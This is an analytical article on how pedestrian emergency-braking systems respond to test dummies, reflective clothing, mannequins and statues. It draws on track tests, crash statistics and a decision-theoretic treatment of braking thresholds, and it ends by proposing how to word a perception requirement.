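The best evidence that the dummy's appearance affects results comes from IIHS. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. All three systems used cameras, and two also used radar. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing at a crosswalk, from the near side in some runs and the far side in others.

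The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothes
- black clothes under a reflective running jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and major joints
- white clothes

The strips are based on a well-established finding that human drivers recognise a person at night more easily when they can see the joints moving. The researchers tested every outfit with no road lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level that US highway authorities recommend at crosswalks. The cars used their low beams, except in some extra runs on high beams with the dummy in black. The researchers ran each combination of outfit, lighting and direction up to three times, stopping early if a car clearly responded or clearly didn't.

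The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs, but the rate varied widely between them. The CR-V hit it in 84% of 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Forester in one of 53. The table shows the percentage of its speed that each car lost before reaching the dummy, where 100% means that it stopped in time.

| Dummy's clothes and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
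| Black, no road lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no road lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux, low beams | Some reduction | 84% | 100% |
| White, low beams | 0% unlit, over 40% with road lighting | 34% on average | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53–62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one run |

The CX-5 slowed for a dummy in plain black clothes on an unlit road, but it never slowed when the same dummy wore reflective strips, even under 20 lux of light. The dummy's size, speed and path had not changed. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the bright strips as separate pieces rather than as a whole human form. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, though usually on fluorescent fabric, which this study did not test.

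The CX-5 also did much better with black clothes than with white under 20 lux of lighting, as one would expect from a car tuned to the usual dummy, which wears a black shirt and blue trousers. But the CR-V slowed more for white clothes under road lighting than for black clothes on high beams, so the pattern doesn't hold across cars. With at most six runs for each outfit and lighting level, a few odd runs could also shift an average considerably.

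Tuning to the dummy is only one explanation for these failures. Reflective material can be so bright that the camera loses detail around it, and a training set may contain too few people in reflective clothing at night. In both cases, the car would miss a real person in the same outfit. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the specifications for test dummies "may encourage narrow design", but their experiment compares one dummy outfit with another, not a dummy with a person. The Forester also shows that a maker can build a robust system under the same standard tests as everyone else.

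The results suggest that a rating can overstate a car's performance. Carrier Management (2025) reports that in IIHS's earlier night-time rating, the Forester was "superior" and the CR-V "advanced", the next grade down. IIHS had not rated the CX-5. A buyer would hardly guess from those grades that the Forester would hit the dummy once and the CR-V in more than four out of five runs. Clothing explains only part of the difference, because the CR-V also failed to slow for plain black clothes when using low beams without road lighting.

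The motoring organisation AAA ran a similar comparison with full high-visibility workwear. For its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), human drivers drove four recent cars at 40 km/h towards a crossing adult dummy, five times in each condition. When the car gave a warning, the driver released the accelerator but did not brake. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting.

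| Runs in which the car avoided the dummy | Day, standard clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
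| All four cars | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

As a group, the cars did slightly better when the dummy wore high-visibility workwear, but the Accord did worse. At night it braked in three of the five runs with standard clothes and in none of the five with workwear. If clothing made no difference, all three braking runs would still fall in the standard group by chance about one time in twelve, so the Accord's result is weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing alongside the IIHS trials, in which another Honda never slowed when the dummy wore either reflective outfit.

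The Tesla's daytime results suggest that it was not tuned to the standard dummy, because it responded better when the dummy wore workwear. With the dummy in its standard clothes, the car warned the driver every time but never applied its emergency brakes. Its regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver lifts off the accelerator, was just enough to avoid the dummy three times, and the car hit it twice at about 26 km/h. When the dummy wore workwear, the emergency brakes engaged in all five runs.

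Larger changes of shape seem to matter more than colour, at least by day. In more than 1,000 Canadian track runs with 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021, jacket colour had no clear effect. But all five cars tested with an adult dummy that had a hat, dark jacket, bag and umbrella avoided it less often than the plain dummy. Two cars were tested with a dummy on a scooter and recognised it at least as well as usual, perhaps because a scooter leaves the outline of the body intact. An umbrella hides the head and shoulders, and people carry umbrellas when the road is wet and the light is poor.

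All of these experiments used the standard adult or child figures, so they don't test other body sizes, postures or skin tones.

### What crash records show

Automatic braking for pedestrians reduces crashes with people, so cars do not respond only to dummies. Estimates of the reduction vary widely.

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared otherwise identical cars with and without pedestrian braking, using US models on which it was optional. The crash reports came from 18 states and covered 1,483 pedestrian crashes. Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% fewer than the 41.6 for cars without it. After accounting for the model, headlight quality, the driver's age and sex, and other factors, the difference shrank to 27%.

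The detailed results depend on a second method, because insurance records don't show how much of its time a car spends on dark or fast roads. This method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses a crash that pedestrian braking should not affect, being struck from behind, as a measure of how much a group of cars is on the road:

odds ratio = (pedestrian crashes ÷ struck-from-behind crashes, with the system) ÷ (the same ratio without it)

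A ratio of 0.68 means a 32% reduction. IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked the US government to require pedestrian braking that works in all light conditions, includes the full results. The first row of the table comes from the insurance comparison and the others from 646 crashes with enough detail for the second method.

| Conditions | Change in pedestrian crashes | 95% confidence interval |
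|---|---|---|
| All | −27% | −38% to −14% |
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | −32% | −55% to +2% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | −34% | −54% to −5% |
| Speed limit 40–45 mph (64–72 km/h) | −22% | −45% to +19% |
| Speed limit 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | +32% | −30% to +150% |
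| Car not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% |
| Car turning | +10% | −29% to +68% |

Cicchino found no sign of a benefit in the conditions where the table shows increases. Those increases don't show that the system causes crashes, because their intervals are very wide and include zero. The difference between daylight and unlit darkness was statistically significant, as was the difference between turning and not turning, but the differences between speed limits were not.

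A much larger American dataset gives a smaller effect. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with crash reports from 16 states in *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). Cars with pedestrian braking had 4,168 relevant injury crashes and 290,485 struck-from-behind crashes, a ratio of 1.43%. Cars without it had 12,883 and 660,072, a ratio of 1.95%. The first ratio is about 26% lower than the second, but after accounting for factors such as the driver, the surroundings and the car's age, the analysts estimated a reduction of 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%.

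A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), estimated reductions of 8.5% for crashes with any injury (interval 3.6% to 13.2%), 7.9% for moderate or worse injuries (2.1% to 13.3%) and 10.0% for serious or fatal ones (1.5% to 17.8%). Neither analysis detected a difference between light conditions or speed limits, although PARTS warns that it may have had too few crashes to find one. For comparison, the same study estimated that automatic braking prevents about 49% of crashes into the back of another vehicle.

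Part of the gap between 27% and 9% arises because PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some of the systems may not have been able to detect. Cicchino's comparison of identical models controls better for differences between cars, but buyers who pay extra for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, which would make the system look better than it is.

*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) used Swedish police and emergency hospital reports on 2,160 pedestrian and 3,374 cyclist collisions. Cars that could brake automatically for pedestrians, cyclists or both had a crash risk about 20% lower, give or take 10 percentage points, than cars that could not. The estimated reduction in darkness was also about 20%, but it was not statistically significant.

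In the Swedish data, people hit by cars with the system had injuries no milder than those of people hit by other cars. Amin and colleagues suggest that the systems may either avoid a crash completely or not brake at all. If so, the main weakness is in recognising the person in time rather than in how hard the car brakes. AAA's Accord behaved much like this at night, giving no warning and hitting the dummy at full speed in seven of its ten runs.

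### Why crash records can't isolate the dummy

It is tempting to compare these reductions with the success rates on test tracks and blame the dummy for the difference. Suppose a car avoids the dummy in 90% of runs, but crash records show a reduction of only 27%. One explanation is that the car recognises people just as well as dummies, but only 30% of real crashes happen in conditions that its system can handle:

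0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

Another possibility is that the system could handle every crash but recognises people much less reliably than dummies. Either possibility would produce the same 27%, so we can't tell from the crash figure which is true.

The records also leave out much of what happened in each crash. The PARTS data show whether the factory fitted the system, but not whether the driver had switched it off or whether it activated. Police reports rarely give the car's actual speed or how suddenly the pedestrian appeared, and many minor collisions are never reported to the police.

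Cicchino's study comes a little closer to the standard track tests by excluding crashes on unlit roads at night, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, and during turns. For the remaining crashes, the pedestrian crash rate was 49% lower for cars with the system than for cars without it, with an interval of 32% to 62%. AAA's cars avoided the dummy in a much larger share of daytime runs, 18 out of 20. But AAA's cars were newer, the road was dry, and the dummy always walked out at the same speed with nothing in front of it. These differences could explain the whole gap without any tuning.

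A better approach would be to check whether cars that do well with the dummy also have fewer crashes with people. PARTS has tried this for braking behind other vehicles. Models that failed a US government test, in which the car approaches a slower vehicle target at 45 mph (72 km/h), had lower estimated effectiveness than average. But the link was inconsistent, because models with no recorded result did better than average. PARTS did not publish a similar comparison for pedestrian dummies. Equipped cars had only about 4,200 relevant crashes, so dividing them by test score would leave small groups, but the number grows every year.

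### The child-mannequin videos

The most public dispute over dummies concerns Tesla. In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign group founded by the software executive Dan O'Dowd, published videos of a Model 3 hitting a child-sized mannequin on a closed track. The group said the car was running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software.

Tesla demanded that the group take the videos down, calling them defamatory. It argued that the tests misrepresented its technology and disregarded the results of independent testing organisations. Some owners claimed that the software had been off or that the driver had overridden it. Others pointed out that O'Dowd's company sells software to the car industry. A few filmed their own tests, in which their cars stopped for mannequins and for real children. YouTube removed some of these videos, and NHTSA warned the public against using people, especially children,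 to test cars.

The Dawn Project staged another demonstration in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, shortly before Tesla launched its robotaxi service there. A Model Y drove past a stopped school bus with flashing warning lights and hit a child-sized mannequin that came out in front of the car. The group reported the same result in eight runs. Tesla generally says that a driver must supervise its driving software at all times and be ready to brake.

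Defenders of Tesla also object that software may be right not to identify a mannequin as a child. This is a fair reply to the claim that the car would have hit a real child. Nobody had shown that these mannequins looked like children to the car's cameras. Makers of approved dummies must show such a likeness for the sensors they name. A rigid figure also lacks a child's movements, which the software may use to recognize one.

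The objection is much weaker as an excuse for the car's behaviour, because even a lifeless figure in the lane is an obstacle to avoid. The videos don't show that the software had classified the figure as a mannequin, rather than missing it or detecting it too late. In Austin, the car also had to stop for the school bus, whether or not a child was nearby.

The videos are therefore reasonable evidence that something went wrong, but poor evidence of how often the car would hit a child. The Dawn Project could have made a stronger case by repeating the runs with an approved child dummy, releasing the car's logs to show that the software was active, and letting a neutral laboratory choose the conditions.

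The owners' videos are even weaker evidence. A parent who films a car stopping for a child three times has put the child in danger and learned very little about how often the car fails. If a car fails in a fraction f of encounters, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, so a car that fails in 63% of encounters would still succeed three times in a row 5% of the time.

### The case for dummies

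Volunteers could not replace dummies in these tests. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1% of runs, a laboratory would need 299 successes in a row. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the car would hit about three people on average in that many runs, which would be unacceptable even if they had consented. A safety driver ready to brake would spoil the measurement by intervening in the runs where the car seemed about to fail.

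A dummy can also repeat the same walk as often as necessary. Two volunteers never cross a road in the same way, and a volunteer who has seen a car fail to brake will walk differently the next time. The best evidence about the limits of dummy tests comes from other dummy tests, which rely on this consistency. Without it, Kidd and Spivey could not have attributed the CX-5's failures to reflective strips.

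Dummy tests are better at exposing weak systems than at certifying strong ones. A car's failure to stop for a good dummy is informative because the dummy's outline, size and radar echo are supposed to fall within the human range, so a real pedestrian could look much the same to the car's sensors. A pass is less informative because people vary in ways that the dummy does not. This advantage depends on the dummy's quality. A reassembled dummy can reflect radar differently, so testers should repeat a surprising failure before relying on it.

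Track tests have also found weaknesses that later appeared in crash records. In AAA's 2019 tests, cars hit the dummy in all 16 night runs. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that most of the eight small SUVs driven at dummies on a dark track did clearly worse than in daylight, especially with low beams. The exception used only radar, which doesn't need light, but it performed worst in daylight. Cicchino's crash data, mostly from the same generation of cars, showed no benefit on unlit roads at night. The data also showed no benefit when cars were turning, a situation in which AAA's 2019 tests had found problems. This agreement would be surprising if cars responded to dummies and people in completely different ways.

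Tests with dummies have also led makers to fit and improve these systems. In 2019, IIHS made a good pedestrian rating a condition of its main safety award. Three in five of the vehicles it tested then offered pedestrian braking, and one in five earned the top grade. Two years later, nearly nine in ten offered it, and nearly half of the systems tested earned the top grade. AAA's night results rose from 0 of 16 runs in 2019 to 12 of 20 with the newer cars. Makers developed these systems largely with dummies, and the systems prevent about one in twelve injury crashes with real people by even the lowest of the crash estimates.

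The crash records do not yet confirm the recent improvement. In the January 2025 analysis, PARTS compared cars from 2015 to 2019 with those from 2020 to 2023 and found a difference in pedestrian-braking effectiveness that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). The cars AAA tested are too new to be in that data, so it does not show whether their better results at night carry over to people.

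### What recordings and simulation add

Recordings let engineers test software on real people without putting anyone at risk. For example, a car's cameras may have recorded a woman with an umbrella stepping out between two vans, and the driver braking just in time. Engineers can run a new version of the software on that recording and note when it first detects her. If the car was travelling at 40 km/h and the software detects her when she is 10 metres away, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop the car in 7.7 metres. If it detects her at 6 metres, the car would hit her at about 19 km/h.

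In replay, the recorded car does not respond to the new software, so once the software would have braked, the rest of the recording shows the road from the wrong position. Replay therefore works well for measuring detection but poorly for anything that happens afterwards.

The selection of recordings can also hide the worst failures. If a car saves a clip only when its system detects a pedestrian, the collection will leave out the people the system missed. Saving clips when the driver suddenly brakes or steers avoids this problem, as does recording with a second sensor that checks the first.

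Simulation can show what happens after the car brakes. Engineers can also change the speed, the light or the moment when someone steps out, and run thousands of versions overnight. They can include situations that would be too dangerous to stage even with a dummy, such as a child running out in front of a car with another car close behind it. But a computer-generated pedestrian is also a stand-in for a person. If its skin, clothes or movements are unrealistic in ways that affect the detector, the results may be wrong, and a maker can tune its software to the simulated figure just as it can to the dummy.

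A fairly simple experiment could compare dummies with people directly, at least for detection. A volunteer and a dummy in identical clothes would take turns standing and walking beside a closed road, behind a barrier to keep the volunteer out of the path of traffic. A car would drive past and record how far away it first detected each of them. Repeating this with volunteers of different ages, builds and skin tones would show whether the dummy is easier to detect than most people, and for which cars.

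## How a car should respond to a human-shaped object, and how to write that requirement

Even a car that detected people and dummies equally well would sometimes be unsure whether the figure ahead was alive. It would then have to brake or drive on, and the better choice depends on how likely the figure is to be a person and how much harm each mistake would do.

### The braking threshold

Suppose a car is heading straight for a motionless figure. Let p be the probability that the figure is a living person, B the harm from braking needlessly and H the harm from hitting a person. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents the collision and that hitting a lifeless figure does no harm.

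If the car brakes, it makes a mistake only when the figure is lifeless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. If it drives on, it makes a mistake only when the figure is a person, so the expected cost is p × H. Braking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If H is 1,000 times B, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should therefore brake even when it calculates a 99.8% chance that the figure is a mannequin. The ratio of 1,000 is only an example. A ratio of 100 would raise the threshold to about 1%, and a ratio of 10,000 would lower it to about 0.01%, but both are far below 50%, the cut-off that would minimise the number of mistakes.

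B also has to include the rare occasions when needless braking hurts someone. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* describes a collision in May 2026, about an hour after the bus's first trip with passengers. When an oncoming tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated bus braked hard from 27 km/h to a stop in 2.84 seconds. A tram 12 metres behind, travelling at 28 km/h, hit it at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt. The operator concluded that the tram had probably followed too closely, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Sudden stops can also injure passengers without a collision. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 297* describes a woman falling from her seat to the floor when an automated shuttle stopped abruptly in 2020.

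B and H both change from moment to moment. B is higher with a tram close behind than on an empty road, and H is higher at 50 km/h than at 10 km/h. A gentler response also has a lower threshold. If easing off early is a fiftieth as harmful as an emergency stop and would still prevent the collision, the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.002%. A car that detects a doubtful figure from far away should therefore slow a little at once. It should brake hard only if gentle braking can no longer prevent the collision and the estimated probability that the figure is a person is still above the threshold for hard braking.

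A car that brakes hard when p is just above 0.1% will make almost 1,000 needless emergency stops for every person it avoids. Few drivers would tolerate that, and some would switch the system off, so B should include the harm to people the car would later hit with its braking disabled. This is a good reason to doubt that H is as much as 1,000 times B for a system that drivers can turn off.

Engineers also can't simply set the detector's score threshold at 0.001, because a detector's score is not necessarily a probability. They have to check that, among figures given an estimated 0.1% probability of being a person, about one in 1,000 is a person. Even 10,000 such figures would include only about ten people, so the check takes a lot of data.

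### In the lane and beside the road

The same human shape is much more likely to be a person in some places than in others. In an invented example, 990 of 1,000 motionless figures in traffic lanes are people, as are 500 of 1,000 outside clothes shops. If a classifier recognises 99% of the mannequins but mistakes 1% of the people for mannequins, half of the figures it labels as mannequins in the lanes will be people, compared with 1% outside the shops.

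| | In traffic lanes | Outside clothes shops |
|---|---|---|
| People | 990 | 500 |
| Mannequins | 10 | 500 |
| People classified as mannequins | About 10 | 5 |
| Mannequins classified as mannequins | About 10 | 495 |
| Chance that a "mannequin" is a person | 50% | 1% |

In the lane, half of the figures that this rather good classifier labels as mannequins are people, which is 500 times the braking threshold. Outside the shops, only 1% are people, but that is still ten times the threshold, which seems to imply that a car should brake hard outside every clothes shop.

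It shouldn't, because the formula assumed that the figure was already in the car's path. For a figure beside the road, the car also needs q, the probability that a person standing there would end up in front of the car if it didn't brake. The rule then becomes

p × q > B ÷ (B + H)

If one in 10,000 people outside a shop steps out in front of a given car, q is 0.01%, and the product stays below the threshold even if the car is certain that the figure is a person. For a figure in the lane, q is close to 1. So the car should brake for a probable mannequin in its lane, but should not brake hard for a person just standing on the pavement.

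A car should avoid any solid figure in its lane, whatever the figure is. A bronze statue could injure the people inside, and a fallen mannequin could jam under the car. The car therefore needs to detect only whether the figure is solid, how big it is and where it is. *Phantom Menace* illustrates why the car must check for solidity. Researchers projected an image of a human body onto a street, a speed-limit sign onto a tree and false lane markings onto a road. A Tesla and a Renault, neither of which used lidar, swerved, stopped or slowed in response.

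Detector scoring could give more weight to mistakes in the lane, where they matter more. Yang and Peng (2024), in *PLoc*, suggest giving a person in the road a weight of 1.0 and a person on the pavement 0.5. They relabelled images from a Chinese driving dataset by location and tested ten detectors, all of which did worse on people in the road. The best had an average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed people and false reports) of 0.120 for people off the road and 0.066 for people on it. Both scores are very low, but they show that a single average can hide poor performance on the people in most danger. They don't show that being in the road makes a person harder to detect, because the two groups may differ in size, distance and number. The proposed weights also look too close together, since the chance of a collision differs between the two places by far more than a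 factor of two.

The class of an object beside the road matters mainly because the car uses it to predict movement. The car predicts that a litter bin will stay where it is and that a pedestrian will walk. Slashdot's *Should Waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks*, which summarises a Washington Post article, reports that Waymo's cars use "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, when deciding whether to stop. Neither a statue nor a person who stands at the kerb until the car has stopped gives such a signal.

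A careful car will therefore stop for both and then decide how long to wait. Suppose that 1,000 motionless figures at crossings consist of 900 people who want to cross, 90 who are there for another reason and ten statues. Those who want to cross set off an average of three seconds after the car stops, with the same fraction of those remaining leaving each second. The share of them still waiting after t seconds is e^(−t/3), or about 0.13% after 20 seconds. That leaves about one person who wants to cross, 90 who don't and ten statues.

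After 20 seconds, a figure that hasn't moved is therefore very unlikely to be about to cross, but it is still about 90% likely to be a person. Waiting greatly improves the car's prediction of what the figure will do next, but provides very little evidence about whether it is alive. The car would be right to stop predicting that the figure will walk, but relabelling it as a statue would usually be a mistake.

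### Cases on public roads

Apart from staged tests, there seems to be no documented case of a car on a public road braking or waiting for a statue, shop mannequin or scarecrow. The phantom pedestrians in the OECD record, which drivers noticed in tunnels as well as graveyards, appeared only on dashboard displays.

The nearest case comes from John McDermid, a British professor who advises the government on autonomous vehicles. He described a driverless car that made an emergency stop because its software mistook life-size actors in a film advertisement on the side of a bus for people standing in the road. DMNews' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, citing The Telegraph, adds that there were no reported injuries. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline but later says that McDermid didn't mention the company. The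 film was from 2015 and McDermid gave no date for the incident, so it may have involved an experimental car from a decade ago.

A picture of a truck also caused a collision in China. Wu (2024), in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says*, reports that a Li Auto car braked on a highway because its driver-assistance system mistook a truck on a roadside billboard for a real one, and another vehicle hit the car from behind.

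Self-driving cars have waited a long time for things that were not in their way. In December 2025, a Waymo stopped at a narrow bridge during a holiday boat parade in Los Angeles and blocked a one-way street. Wilkins, in *Waymo Paralyzed by Parade, Blocks Traffic for 45 Minutes*, quotes a witness who said that people "weren't directly in the way". A car that can't predict whether living people beside the road will move would presumably have the same trouble with statues.

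Cars can also get stuck without detecting any human shape. Route Fifty's *Roadside Objects Can Trick Driverless Cars* (2022) describes research in which cardboard boxes and bicycles at the roadside caused driverless vehicles to stop permanently on empty roads and at junctions. Correctly classifying a statue as an object would not have prevented this kind of failure, because the cars were also too cautious about objects.

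The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that cars handle statues and mannequins well. A robotaxi that slows for two seconds because of a mannequin leaves no crash report, and a passenger might not notice why it slowed. The company could find such events in its logs, but it would need a reason to look for them.

### Three ways to define the class

A carmaker could count every human-shaped object as a pedestrian. This is the safest choice when the detector is unsure, because no one loses protection by resembling a mannequin. Annotators can apply the rule by looking at the image, and the labels don't train the detector to rely on misleading cues such as a nearby shop window. The rule also fits the dummy tests, in which a lifeless figure has to count as a pedestrian.

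If a car predicts that a statue will walk, as it would for a pedestrian, it may slow down every time it passes and wait at the crossing until somebody intervenes. Simple rules can remove only some of these objects. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that if a pedestrian must be under 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, engineers can use that limit to filter out false positives. That limit would exclude a monumental statue but not a life-size one, and it would wrongly exclude a performer on stilts.

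Alternatively, the carmaker could reserve the pedestrian class for people and leave everything else to general obstacle detection. This matches the ordinary meaning of "pedestrian" and keeps statues out of the data from which the car learns how people move. It need not make the lane more dangerous, since a car can stop for a solid object without classifying it. Some slow vehicles already work roughly like this. Heavy Duty Trucking describes an automated shuttle programmed to stop 9.8 feet (3 metres) from any obstacle. The shuttle detected a truck and began to slow 98 feet (30 metres) from the point of impact, though they still collided. Stopping for everything is tolerable at shuttle speeds, but in trials of similar shuttles, cyclists who overtook closely could set off abrupt braking.

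A detector that has to exclude mannequins will sometimes mistake a person for one. In the clothes-shop example, it would classify five of the 500 people as obstacles, and the car would predict that they would stay still. Obstacle detection would still detect one who stepped into the lane, but the car might have lost the second or so of warning that a pedestrian prediction would have given. People who stand very still or dress unusually would be most at risk.

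The remaining option is to record that an object is human-shaped and separately estimate whether it is likely to move. The car first treats the object as a pedestrian and downgrades it only after long observation or if a map shows a statue there. This lets the car wait for a motionless person without waiting indefinitely for a statue. Annotators can also keep information that would be lost with a plain pedestrian box.

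A numerical attribute for likely movement works better than a new "mannequin" class. Detectors commonly choose the class with the highest score, and such a detector would label an object a mannequin if it scored 0.51 for mannequin and 0.49 for pedestrian. With the attribute, a human-shaped object remains a pedestrian for every other purpose.

The main objection is that any method for downgrading statues could also downgrade a person. A street performer painted bronze may stand motionless for minutes and then step down. A map may still show a statue that the town removed last week, with a tourist now standing in its place. These cases are rare, but a careless downgrade could be fatal, so how it changes the car's behavior matters as much as its accuracy. A person mistaken for a statue can survive if the downgrade changes only how long the car waits and how slowly it then passes, but may not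 if it removes the figure from the list of things to avoid.

That makes the attribute the best of the three designs, but only if the downgrade has very little effect. A simple braking system that never waits at crossings gains much less from the attribute and could reasonably treat every human shape as a pedestrian.

### What research and standards offer

A requirement has to state this choice, but researchers have long doubted that anyone can fully specify "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, assumes complete requirements that engineers can check at every stage. Rules only partly capture categories such as "pedestrian", and people need examples to learn the rest. A set of training images can't fill the gap, because it is finite and doesn't determine the right answer for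 cases outside it. Schwirten and colleagues similarly argue that no finite set of rules in a labelling guide could cover every case.

Even an incomplete specification is useful. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the software methods that ISO 26262 recommends remain usable under different conditions, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. With a specification, 97% of the testing methods remain usable even if engineers can't understand the software's inner workings, compared with about 52% if they can understand them but have no specification. For a neural network, whose inner workings are hard to interpret, a written requirement therefore helps mainly with testing.

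*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) sets out what such a requirement should contain. The requirement should list what the car must perceive about a pedestrian, such as pose, movement and activity, and the conditions that affect perception, such as clothing, lighting and occlusion. It should also give the detection range for each scenario and limits on uncertainty and delay.

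Czarnecki and Salay call the mannequin problem conceptual uncertainty, meaning that people can interpret the definition of a class differently. It affects the choice of training scenes as well as the labels, since developers who are unsure whether mannequins are relevant won't know whether to collect scenes that contain them. They suggest measuring it by how often annotators disagree. Their example definition is "a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". That clearly excludes mannequins, but a reader could still wonder whether "within a road" includes the pavement.

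*The missing link* (2021) defines a perception task more formally, as a function T that gives the correct output for every input:

T : X → Y

A pedestrian detector maps each camera image to a set of boxes around objects. It gives one output for each image, so if a person and a mannequin produce identical images, it must give the same output for both. In that case, no detector using a single image can meet a requirement to box living people but not mannequins. Engineers can solve this by defining the class by appearance, asking for a probability that the figure is alive, or adding input such as earlier frames or a map.

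Once engineers have chosen a definition, they still need error rates. *Pacti* (2023) includes an example in which a car should stop at a crosswalk only if it detects a pedestrian. The detector chooses between a pedestrian, another object and an empty crosswalk, and a table shows how often it confuses them. The engineers work out the lowest acceptable detection rates from the required probability that the whole car behaves correctly. Suppose the car must stop for 99.9% of pedestrians, and it stops correctly after 99.95% of correct detections. If a wrong detection always leads to failure, the detector must recognise at least 0.999 ÷ 0.9995, or 99.95%, of pedestrians. A statue would count as another object, so the same table could include a limit on stopping for statues. But the method takes the three classes as given, so it doesn't help engineers decide which one a mannequin belongs to.

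The requirement could be based on human performance. Researchers at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo have proposed that a detector should recognise an object in a degraded photograph, such as a blurred or darkened one, if people still can. For mannequins, researchers could show drivers recordings of people and mannequins at different distances and note the distance at which drivers can tell them apart. If drivers can do so only within 15 metres, a carmaker would need strong evidence before letting a car with similar cameras dismiss a figure at 40 metres as a mannequin.

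Waymo has already used a human benchmark for braking. In January 2026, one of its robotaxis hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before impact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the child had minor injuries. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). This comparison depends on the company's own model and doesn't address whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly near a school. A similar benchmark could specify how long an attentive driver waits for a motionless figure before moving on.

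The safety standards provide procedures rather than a definition. Engineers can use ISO 21448 to identify a statue at a crossing as a triggering condition, assess the risk and change the design. Salay and Czarnecki noted that its 2018 draft addressed performance limits through hazard analysis and vehicle testing, without setting requirements for software development. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but sets no pass-or-fail performance figures. A developer could therefore include or exclude mannequins under either standard, but would have to justify the choice.

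Engineers often avoid detailed perception requirements. One interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that precise specifications for every function of a self-driving system would be quite hard to write, so the team relied on high-level measures of safety and comfort. Another described using several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that they would be very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If two detectors each miss 1% of people independently, both will miss only one person in 10,000. But a strange costume may make both miss the same person. A statue also has a human outline to both camera and lidar, so agreement between them is poor evidence that it is alive. A better use of parallel detectors, proposed in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, is to treat disagreement between them as a sign that one may have failed.

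Once someone has written a definition, software can help apply it. In 2025 and 2026, Vats and colleagues developed software that checks labels against a written guide. A carmaker that changed its rule for mannequins could use something similar to find the affected images. The interviews suggest another reason to automate such checks. One engineer warned that changing a machine-learning model can drastically affect other parts of the system, so a car that passed a mannequin test may need retesting after every major update.

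### A model requirement

A typical one-line requirement might be "The system shall detect all pedestrians." It doesn't specify whether a mannequin counts as a pedestrian, how far away the system must detect pedestrians, or what the car should do next. No car could meet it, because some people are completely hidden. A supplier could also claim that a system meets it even if the car waits forever at a statue, because the requirement covers only detecting pedestrians.

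The following wording is more useful. The numbers are illustrative, and a carmaker would need to justify its own.

1. The car shall treat every visible living person on foot within 60 metres as a pedestrian, whatever their clothing, posture or movement. It shall do the same for any solid figure that at least one in ten trained reviewers, shown the same recording, cannot rule out as a living person.
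2. The car shall avoid every solid object in its path that is more than 15 centimetres high, whatever its class.
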